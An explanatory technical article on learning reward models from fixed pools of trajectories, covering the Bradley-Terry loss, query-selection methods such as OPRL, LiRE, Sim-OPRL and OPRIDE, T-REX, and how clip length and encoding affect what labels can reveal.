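# Learning reward models from a fixed pool of trajectories, and how the encoding of a trajectory affects the result

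## What is learned from stored trajectories, and what an encoding is

Reward learning uses people's judgements to infer a numerical measure, the reward, of how well a system behaves. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a training algorithm adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its total reward. Writing a good reward by hand is often difficult. One alternative is to show a person two recordings of behaviour, called trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a reward to many such answers. Sometimes all the trajectories come from an existing archive and no new ones are recorded, so the reward must be learned from a fixed pool.

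### A simulated epidemic

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a simulated epidemic in which a controller sets the level of lockdown, in five stages from 0 to 4. At each of 192 steps, the controller lowers, keeps or raises the stage. The state is the 312 numbers the simulator outputs at a step, and the action is the controller's move. A transition, written (s, a, s'), consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of 192 transitions in a run, a clip is a contiguous piece of a trajectory, and the pool is the archive of recorded runs. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and different policies produce different trajectories.

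A reward is a number for one transition, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or clip. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't. One of the two epidemic rewards in their study is a weighted sum of three reward features, which are measured quantities of a transition: the fraction of the population in critical condition, the severity of the current stage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the size of the change in stage since the previous step. The weights are −10, −0.1 and −0.02, respectively. A step from stage 3 to stage 4 (severity 1), with 0.2% of people in critical condition, has a reward of −0.02 − 0.1 − 0.02 = −0.14.

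Here are two invented trajectories under that reward, with each feature added up over the 192 steps.

| Feature total | Weight | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical fraction | −10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Severity of the stage | −0.1 | 40 | 28 |
| Changes of stage | −0.02 | 10 | 20 |
| Return | | −7.2 | −9.2 |

Trajectory A has stricter rules and fewer critical cases, and it scores 2 higher. A person who compares both runs and picks A gives a preference label, a judgement that one trajectory or clip is better than another or that the two are equal.

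The recorded transitions alone do not settle which reward is right, and only the labels can show which one a person has in mind. The second epidemic reward in the same study has the same three terms and a fourth, a political penalty for tightening restrictions when infections are low. The penalty is 10 if nobody is infected, critical or dead, and it shrinks to zero as their combined share of the population reaches 0.5%. Suppose trajectory A includes one tightening at a share of 0.25%, and B includes none below the threshold. The penalty of 2.5 lowers A to −9.7, which makes B the better run even though the recorded transitions are the same.

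### From labels to a reward

To learn from labels one needs a link between returns and judgements. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It makes the probability of preferring A a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the learned rewards over A. If the learned reward gives the returns in the table, the difference is 2 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. Under the model, roughly 12 labels in 100 would then go to B. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

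Training starts from an arbitrary reward and changes its parameters until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

where P is the predicted probability that A wins and μ is 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if the person prefers B, and ½ for a tie. With P at 0.88, a label for A costs 0.13 and a label for B costs 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − μ, so the surprising label pushes on the parameters about seven times as hard as the expected one. The total loss is the sum over all labelled pairs. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and they drop those pairs.

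Papers differ on which preference each value of μ stands for, so the convention is worth checking before copying a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define 0 as "the first is preferred", but the loss in their main text swaps the two terms and, taken literally, would train the reward model to favor the rejected option. The loss in their appendix matches the definition.

Since only differences between scores enter the model, comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. Adding 5 to each step, for example, adds 960 to the return of every 192-step run, which cancels in each comparison. It does not cancel between trajectories of different lengths. Multiplying all rewards by ten does change the predictions, because a gap of 2 between scores becomes 20, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring trajectory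 is preferred rises to nearly 1. The size of the learned rewards therefore also reflects how consistent the labels are. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread before they train a policy on them.

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people err, and it may not be a good one. At a gap of 20 between returns, it gives the "wrong" answer a chance of about two in a billion, and people make mistakes more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is chosen at random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. For labels that a language model supplies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead assume no noise, so that the higher return is always preferred, and use linear programming to look for weights that satisfy every label.

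### From demonstrations to a fixed pool

Many of these methods come from settings in which the learner could always produce more behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that they could drive competently but could not write down how they traded off following distance, speed and lane changes. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so a policy whose totals match an expert's does as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. Adding up features over a trajectory, as in the table above, comes from this argument. However, the method needed expert demonstrations and solved a new reinforcement learning problem in every round.

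For some tasks, such as moving a robot arm with many joints, a person can hardly give a demonstration. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare two trajectories. Their system generated the trajectories for each question, constrained to obey the dynamics of the vehicle or robot.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to neural networks. Their method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. The second cuts clips of one to two seconds from the new trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and passes the update back to the policy. This loop is online because the policy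 keeps producing new behaviour, which is labelled and used to update the reward model. With 700 human labels, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also tested a reward model trained only on labeled clips from the beginning of training, while the policy went on learning. The results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels in this test came from the true reward, so human error cannot be the cause. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy moving into situations that the early clips did not cover, where the learned reward captured only part of the true one. They concluded that people's feedback has to be interwoven with training.

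Two methods from 2019 learned rewards from stored demonstrations ranked by quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* addressed problems with a finite number of states, while T-REX used neural networks. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) learned both the reward and the policy without acting in the environment, a problem they described as novel. The learner receives a fixed set of trajectories, which may come from random behaviour or from other tasks. It fits a reward to comparisons between pieces of these trajectories, then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded transitions and their rewards.

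"Offline" here means that no new behaviour can be collected, but people can still add labels. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the longer version of that work, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) choose each pair based on the answers so far, and the person watches replays of stored trajectories. In the epidemic example, an official could judge fifty more pairs next month, but nobody could find out how a lockdown missing from the archive would have gone.

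The Pong result applies only partly to this setting. The labelled clips there came from a policy that had barely begun to learn, and the later policy could move far from the behaviour they showed. A pool can hold much more varied behaviour, and, as Shin and colleagues noted in 2021, many offline reinforcement learning algorithms resemble plain imitation of the data, which keeps the policy closer to what the pool contains. But if the learned reward is wrong about a situation outside the pool, it can't be corrected as it could in the loop, because labellers will never see a new clip of that situation. The pool also has to include some bad behaviour for the comparisons to be informative, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that collecting bad behaviour on purpose can be too dangerous in the real world.

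### Two meanings of "offline RLHF"

"Offline RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has two common meanings. In control problems such as robotics or the epidemic, it means fitting a reward to comparisons between stored trajectories and, usually, training a policy on that reward. In work on language models, it means training on a stored dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Some of these language-model methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the model directly on the stored pairs without fitting a separate reward model. A result about rewards for control may therefore have no counterpart in a language-model paper on offline RLHF, since the paper may not have a separate reward model to examine.

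Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use "Offline-RLHF" more narrowly, for only one of their two baselines that learn from a fixed pool. Their own method needs no recorded behaviour.

### Reward models and trajectory rankers

The other baseline, Learning To Rank Real Trajectories, produces a model that takes the feature totals of a whole trajectory and returns one score. That is enough to rank recorded trajectories, and for an evaluation that considers only their order, but the model cannot serve as a reward for training a policy. An algorithm learning whether to tighten restrictions at step 40 needs a number for that transition, which a score of −7.2 for the entire run does not provide.

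A reward model is a learned function that assigns a reward to each transition, while a trajectory ranker scores only whole trajectories. Both can be trained on the same labels with the same loss, and both can predict which of two trajectories a person will prefer, so accurate predictions do not show which one was learned.

The difference nearly disappears when the reward model is a weighted sum of features. The weights that score a run's feature totals can also score a single step, and the step scores add up to the run's score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this property to turn comparisons of totals into a reward for transitions. A nonlinear neural network isn't guaranteed to have this property. If it was trained only on totals over 192 steps, its output for the features of one step is an extrapolation far outside its training data.

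A paper's wording may not settle whether a model scores single transitions or whole trajectories. In their main text, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the Offline-RLHF baseline as a reward model over transitions that can be used directly as a reward. But in the appendix they describe a network that takes all the transitions of a trajectory at once and returns a single number, which would make it a trajectory ranker too.

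### Encodings

Those two baselines differ in their encoding, the form in which a trajectory enters the function that scores it. With the three epidemic features, a summed encoding adds the feature vectors of all steps into one vector, so a run of 192 steps becomes 3 numbers. A concatenated encoding lays the vectors end to end, giving 576 numbers. Christiano and colleagues built their reward with per-step scoring, in which one network scores each transition separately and the scores are added. A network can also process the whole sequence in order and form its own internal summary. The table of trajectories A and B is already a summed encoding, because it gives the number of stage changes in each run but not when they happened.

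## Checking the pool and choosing which pairs to label

It is worth checking whether the reward affects policy performance on a pool before labeling any pairs. On some pools, a policy trained on a meaningless reward performs about as well as one trained on the correct reward. On such pools, preference labels add little, and a good policy is not evidence that the learned reward is good.

### Does the reward matter on this pool?

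Shin and colleagues ran this check on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, then trained a policy as usual and scored it with the true reward. The table gives some of their results for one training algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three runs. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward fast. In Maze2D, a ball should reach a target, and Flow-merge simulates motorway traffic.

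| Dataset | Loss | True rewards | Zero | Constant | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |

The loss is the drop from the true-reward score to the best of the three uninformed scores, divided by the drop from the true-reward score to the worst of them. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets for their main experiments: the last three in the table, HalfCheetah-random (20.0%) and a robot kitchen task (25%). The kitchen task is a doubtful choice because, to one decimal place, its score is 0.3 with either true rewards or all-zero rewards.

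The algorithm itself explains why HalfCheetah-medium barely needs a reward. Advantage-weighted regression first estimates V(s), the average return that follows state s in the data. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

E[ log π(a|s) · exp((R − V(s)) / β) ]

where the average runs over recorded states and actions, R is the return that followed the action, and β controls how strongly good outcomes count. With β at 1, an action whose return was 2 above average gets a weight of about 7.4, and one that was 2 below gets 0.14. Now set every reward to zero. R and V(s) are both zero, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and what remains is

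E[ log π(a|s) ]

This is the objective of behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions. A constant reward has the same effect if all trajectories from a state have equal length, at least in deterministic tasks, since R then always equals V(s). (Early endings break this and leak information about which runs went badly.)

The HalfCheetah policy trained with all rewards set to zero imitates the behavior in its data, which came from a policy that already ran fairly well. The Maze2D recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen goals, so a policy that imitates them doesn't reliably reach any particular target.

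The outcome also depends on the training algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, advantage-weighted regression loses only 4.6%. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, scores 5603 on the same dataset with true rewards, 1145 with a constant reward and −512 with zero rewards. The check should therefore use the algorithm that will train the final policy.

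### Why wrong rewards can still work

Imitation is only part of the explanation, because policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than imitation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, the resulting policies beat behavioural cloning and kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards was given for staying upright.

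Li and colleagues trace this to two things that work together. The first is pessimism, which means that offline algorithms penalise actions whose consequences are not in the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward while staying, over the long run, among the states and actions that the data cover. They call this the survival instinct. Unlike cloning, it takes later steps into account, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids an action that is common in the data but leads to states where the recordings stop.

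The second is a bias in the data. If every policy that stays within the recorded behaviour is a good one, a wrong reward can do little harm. Data from an optimal policy have this property, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Li and colleagues propose a measure of the bias:

bias = J* / (J* − J_min)

J* is an estimate of the best achievable return, and J_min is the lowest true return among the policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and the worst of the three policies has a return of 80, the bias is 5. If its return is 20, the bias is 1.25. When J_min reaches J*, the bias is infinite and the reward is irrelevant.

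Wrong rewards generally did worse than true ones on the varied medium-replay datasets for Hopper and for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. These datasets contain the behaviour of many policies, so there are many ways to stay within the data, and some of them are poor. On most of the HalfCheetah datasets, where every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, wrong rewards at best matched imitation. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

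Both checks require scoring the trained policies with the true reward, which is available in a benchmark but not in an archive whose reward is still unknown. The owner of such an archive can still train policies on several arbitrary rewards and see whether the policies choose differently. This shows whether the reward affects the policies the algorithm produces, but not which policy is better.

### Labelling the pairs on which reward models disagree

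Where the reward does matter, the labels have to supply it, and people's time limits how many there are. Picking pairs at random wastes some of that time on questions whose answers the model could already predict. Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), the method Shin and colleagues propose, looks for pairs whose answers are uncertain:

1. Cut clips from the stored trajectories, pair them at random, and collect labels for a few pairs (5 for Maze2D, 50 for HalfCheetah).
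2. Train seven reward networks on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. The networks start from different random weights, so they end up with different rewards. Each one uses per-step scoring.
3. Score a large number of unlabelled pairs by how uncertain this ensemble is about the answer.
4. Ask the person about the pair with the highest score, or about the top ten in the HalfCheetah runs.
5. Add the new labels, train the networks further, and return to step 3.

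After the last round, the learned reward labels the whole pool for policy training.

Shin and colleagues tried two scores for step 3. One, disagreement, is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict a preference for the first clip. If all seven networks predict the same preference, the score is 0. A split of six to one gives 6/7 × 1/7 = 0.12, five to two gives 0.20, and four to three gives 0.24, the highest score possible with seven networks. The person would label the pair with the four-to-three split.

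Disagreement counts votes and ignores how confident each network is. The other score, information gain, takes confidence into account:

gain = H(average of the p_i) − average of the H(p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that network i gives to the first clip, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Two pairs can both split the networks four to three and still differ greatly in gain. In the first pair, four networks give a probability of 0.95 and three give 0.05. The average is 0.56, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, and each network's own entropy is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.70 bits. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so every network is nearly undecided and the gain is only 0.007 bits. The two pairs have the same disagreement score, but the second probably shows two clips that are almost equally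 good, and a person's answer would add little information.

The next table gives results on the five selected datasets, with advantage-weighted regression as the training algorithm. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on true rewards, and 0 matches a random policy. The labels came from the true returns, and each score is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
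|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| Flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing pairs by disagreement beats choosing them at random on all five tasks, but their own Flow-merge result contradicts this. After ten rounds on Flow-merge, the reward model trained on disagreement queries correctly predicted 88.1% of held-out preferences, against 84.1% for random pairs, yet the policy trained on it was worse. The HalfCheetah-random figure is also easy to misread, because 100 on that scale is a raw score of only 11, while conservative Q-learning reaches 3141 with the same data and the true rewards.

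Changing the algorithm that trains the policy can reverse the ranking of the selection methods. With conservative Q-learning on Maze2D-umaze, disagreement scored 54.8, random selection 87.0 and information gain 100.4. Shin and colleagues suspect that the selection method interacts with the training algorithm. I would not treat any of the rankings as settled, because each score is based on three runs and the reversals are this large.

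Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six people, who labelled clips for a goal-reaching task in the medium maze. The networks could not retrain fast enough between questions, so each person labelled 100 random pairs in advance and the method then picked 15 of them. Random picks scored slightly better on average, at 119.8 compared with 117.3 for picks based on disagreement. With all 600 labels pooled, the two methods were about level at 122.5 and 122.6, while training on true rewards scored 134.6. Shin and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from disagreement to the small number of pairs available, which leaves little to gain from choosing well. The study shows that people's labels can train a policy that gets close to the true-reward score, but it shows little benefit from selecting the questions.

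### Getting more comparisons out of each label

Another way to save labels is to reuse clips. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C follows without a third question. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to build ranked lists. Its method, LiRE, places a new clip by asking the person to compare it with one near the middle of the list. The search continues in the upper half if the new clip is better and in the lower half if it is worse. If the two are equal, the new clip joins the other's rank. Placing a new clip in a list with seven ranks takes at most three questions.

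Any two clips in the finished list then form a training pair. In the experiments, a list built from 100 labels held about 47 clips, so each label yielded about 11 training pairs on average, compared with one per label when separate pairs are labeled. The list offers less variety, though, because 100 labels on separate pairs would have covered 200 clips.

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using new datasets on which they expected the reward to matter. With 500 labels, the policy trained with LiRE pressed a button from above in 67% of attempts, against 12% for OPRL, and closed a box in 52%, against 5%. On the sweep task, OPRL did better, succeeding in 94% of attempts against 78% for LiRE.

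Not all of this gain comes from the lists, since LiRE also changes the preference model. Instead of the Bradley-Terry formula it uses

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

with rewards that are always positive. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the logarithm of the return, and it stretches the differences between rewards at the high end. The button task shows how the two changes combine:

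| | Bradley-Terry | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 9.6% | 36.9% |
| Ranked lists | 12.9% | 67.2% |

With the usual model, the lists add only about three points on this task. Using the lists with the standard loss should therefore give much less than the headline result, though on box-close the lists alone raised success from 10% to 23%.

A ranked list also depends on consistent answers. One mistake early in the search puts a clip in the wrong half of the list, and every training pair derived from its position may be wrong. Even so, when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs. In a test with 200 real labels per method, all from one of the researchers, LiRE reached 91% on a button task, against 43% for separate pairs with the same linear formula. Because each question depends on the previous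 answer, several people can't work on one list at the same time.

Choi and colleagues also combined the lists with OPRL's disagreement score, which improved results on two tasks and worsened them on the button task. They suggest that disagreement may select too many similar clips that are hard to tell apart. The example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 shows the same weakness.

### Asking about the best policy

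OPRL selects pairs for labelling wherever the reward is uncertain, even if they show behaviour no good policy would produce. In the epidemic example, the networks' predictions might differ on which of two disastrous runs is worse. Labelling that pair would improve the reward model without changing the controller. Two later methods choose pairs whose labels would help identify the best policy.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that chooses pairs of simulated trajectories to label. It first uses the pool to train an ensemble of transition models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. It also keeps an ensemble of reward models, as OPRL does, and trains a policy for each one, using the transition models as a simulator. During this training, it subtracts a penalty wherever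 the transition models disagree, which keeps the simulations close to situations that the pool covers. The resulting policies are the candidates for the best policy. The method runs them in the simulator, finds the two trajectories on which the reward models disagree most, and shows those to the person.

The comparisons no longer come from the recordings, but the method still needs no new interaction with the environment. Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to bring a policy within 20 points of the best possible return on a 100-point scale.

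| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 108 | 71 | 50 |

In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 labels, while OPRL with uncertain pairs needed 642. Pace and colleagues point out that in medicine it may also be easier to show experts synthetic patients than real records. However, Sim-OPRL depends on a good transition model. When the pool is small, the model is poor, the number of labels needed rises steeply, and people may have to judge sequences of events that could not happen.

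Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep to recorded clips. Their method trains a value function for each reward model by offline reinforcement learning. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a state, so it takes into account what a good policy could do next, which the reward of a single clip does not. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, the score of a pair is

| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

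Suppose V₁ gives 9 to clip A and 4 to clip B, while V₂ gives 5 and 8. V₁ − V₂ is 4 on A and −4 on B, so the score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the two functions favour different clips. If V₁ gives 9 and 8 and V₂ gives 5 and 4, the score is 0 because V₁ is higher by 4 on both clips. Nobody could detect that shared difference by comparing the two clips.

During policy training, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

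Yang and colleagues allowed only ten labels per task. OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL, and 56.8 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, compared with 27.1. OPRL did better on some tasks, such as a lever-pulling task where it scored 63.2 to OPRIDE's 51.8. Information-directed reward learning, an older method that also selects questions about the best policy, averaged 57.0 on Meta-World and 52.8 on AntMaze. Most of OPRIDE's advantage over OPRL therefore seems to come from selecting questions about the best policy, which both OPRIDE and the older method do.

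Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries while keeping the lower discount. On the sweep task, random pairs scored 28.7, disagreement 18.2 and OPRIDE 78.5. Disagreement did worse than random pairs on four of the seven tasks. Together with the Flow-merge result and the pilot study, this makes me doubt that ensemble disagreement is a safe default when labels are few.

Yang and colleagues ran the wrong-reward check on their own pool. On sweep, zero rewards gave 29.0, so OPRIDE's labels were clearly useful. On a task called push, zero rewards gave 57.5 and OPRIDE 59.1, so the labels helped little. OPRL scored 10.6 on push with its ten labels, far below the zero-reward policy. Part of that gap may come from differences in policy training, since the zero-reward policy used OPRIDE's training algorithm. But a reward learned from ten labels can evidently be worse than none, and the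 zero-reward score is needed to detect this.

### Pools with too little variety

All of these methods are limited to the differences between trajectories that are in the pool or that a model trained on it can simulate. Pace and colleagues varied the quality of the recorded behaviour in their small test problem and found that both methods needed the fewest labels when the behaviour was close to optimal. When it was fully optimal, however, the trajectories were too similar for comparisons to reveal the reward. So although Li and colleagues found that a narrow pool of expert behaviour can train a good policy with almost any reward, such a pool is poorly suited to learning the reward itself.

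The recordings need not show the desired behaviour from start to finish. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a ball moving between random points to teach it to circle an open maze, although no clip contained a full circle. They also used 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole to train a policy to keep the pole upright and the cart in view. The recordings met this goal for 23 of 200 steps on average, and the trained policy met it for 111. The labels could separate good moments from bad ones because the random runs contained enough of both.

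A pool can also look varied but lack the information needed to determine the whole reward. In the epidemic example, trajectory A had 0.30 less in critical cases than B and 12 more in severity. Suppose the differences in these two features have the same ratio in every pair in the pool. On these features, the true weights of −10 and −0.1 put A ahead by 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, and weights of −6 and 0 also put A ahead by 1.8. The two rewards agree on the difference for every pair, so they predict the same label probabilities, and collecting more labels from this pool cannot distinguish them. However, the second reward does not penalize lockdown severity.

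If two reward functions give the same difference in return for every pair the pool can supply, the labels cannot distinguish them under any encoding, whether the model receives sums, concatenated steps or whole sequences. Where the two functions differ, what the model learns depends on its starting weights and how it extrapolates.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, you can check for the problem before collecting any labels by computing the difference in feature totals for many pairs and seeing whether these differences spread out in every direction. The labels will not determine the combination of weights along any direction with no spread. The summed encoding of the three epidemic features has 3 directions to check, and the concatenated encoding has 576.

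## Comparing whole trajectories or fixed-length clips

A person can compare two whole trajectories or two short clips cut from them. Clips are quicker to watch, and a pool contains far more of them, but they leave out what happened before and after. If the two clips in each pair have the same length, the labels can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. In tasks that can end early, that constant can change which policy is best.

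### The constant that equal lengths hide

Take a reward that fits the labels and add a constant c to the reward of every step. If clip A has L_A steps and clip B has L_B steps, the new difference between their returns is

R′(A) − R′(B) = R(A) − R(B) + c (L_A − L_B)

When two clips have equal length, the last term is zero and the constant c cancels, as it did between the 192-step epidemic runs. If A has 80 steps and B has 50, the constant shifts the comparison by 30c in favour of A. With c = 0.1 the shift is 3, which raises the probability that A is preferred from 0.5 to 0.95. Labels therefore contain information about c only when the clips differ in length.

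The constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same number of steps left, as in the epidemic. But many tasks end on success or failure, so the policy affects how many times it receives c. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy then never reaches the goal. But the two reward functions predict the same label for every pair of equally long clips.

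Training still gives the constant some value. Knox and colleagues point out that earlier work set it by shifting the rewards to zero mean, limiting the range of the network's output or penalising large weights, without discussing what each choice assumes about the task. With zero-mean rewards, for example, an agent gains by prolonging any behaviour that is better than the average in the data, even if the person wanted it to end.

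### When episodes can end early

Shin and colleagues work out in an appendix how a constant reward affects advantage-weighted regression when some trajectories end early. Suppose half of the recorded trajectories from some state end after 20 more steps and half after 100, and every step earns 0.05. The returns are 1 and 5, the average is 3, and with β at 1 the actions that led to the long trajectories get a weight of 7.4, against 0.14 for the others. If every step instead costs 0.05, the weights swap. (The appendix describes the weights as proportional to length, but under its own formula they grow exponentially.)

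In Hopper, a fall ends the run, so adding a positive constant to the reward at each step favours staying upright, and adding a negative one favours falling over. In tasks where reaching a goal ends the run, a positive constant favours taking longer to reach it. A reward model trained on clips of equal length can have an offset of either sign in addition to what it learned from the labels.

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem with human labels. They taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where moves use fuel, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50. Both events end the episode. Participants compared clips of three moves, and 50 remained after the removal of those who had misunderstood the game. In the first 1,437 labels, the two clips in each pair had the same number of moves before the episode ended. On a scale where 0 matches random moves and 1 is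 optimal, the policy from the usual preference model scored −12.7.

They then added clips that end early. To make one, they took a clip that finished at the destination or a sheep, removed its first move or two, and padded the end with dummy steps whose reward they fixed at 0. The constant c applies only to real moves, so they can learn the penalty for a move from a pair in which one clip has three real moves and the other has two. With these pairs included, the policy was near optimal. When they removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the score fell back to −12.7.

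The repair assumes that people regard the time after the end as worth nothing, but the labels do not contain this information. Knox and colleagues note that the assumption may be false if finishing frees the agent for other useful work.

### Clips that inherit a label

Ranking ten long runs gives only 45 pairwise comparisons, which is very little for training a neural network. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that gets thousands of training pairs from such a ranking. It draws two ranked trajectories, cuts a clip from each at random, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as preferred, without anyone judging the clips themselves. T-REX uses per-step scoring and the Bradley-Terry loss.

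For three simulated robots, the trajectories had 1,000 steps and the clips had 50. Brown and colleagues used T-REX to train an ensemble of five networks on 5,000 random pairs of clips. In the smallest HalfCheetah experiment, the clips came from nine trajectories, which form 36 ranked pairs, so each pair of trajectories supplied about 139 pairs of clips on average. The trajectories came from a policy at different points in its training, and the researchers deliberately used only the worst ones. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

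| Robot and recordings | Best recording | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Training on Hopper came close to the result with true rewards, although no recording in the first case was half as good. Training on Ant failed with the larger set of recordings, where the learned returns followed the true ones less closely. Ranking the recordings by when the policy produced them, without judging their quality, gave comparable results on most of these tests. If a system improved over time, the order of its archived recordings may therefore be a usable, if noisy, ranking.

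T-REX needs no new behaviour to learn the reward, but Brown and colleagues trained the policies by running them in the simulator. The robots also received a standard penalty for joint effort, which did not make them move forward on its own. A later method, TROFI, uses T-REX rewards to train a policy offline.

With 12 recordings per game, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari video games. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best recording, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. In all eight games, the clip from the better recording started no earlier than the clip it was compared with. This worked better than choosing both clips at random, but it encourages rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits games where progress accumulates.

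In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, which Brown and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also passed the learned rewards through a sigmoid before training the policies, which may also have contributed to the Pong policy's behaviour. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so every additional step added to the total reward, as with the positive constant above.

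### How often a clip contradicts its label

A clip from the better of two trajectories can have a lower return than a clip from the worse one. Suppose the better trajectory has a mean reward of 1.0 per step and the other 0.9, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 at every step. Over n steps, the expected difference between their returns is 0.1n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). At 50 steps these are 5 and 10, so the clip from the better trajectory has the lower return about 31% of the time. At 1,000 steps they are 100 and 44.7, and the chance falls to about 1%.

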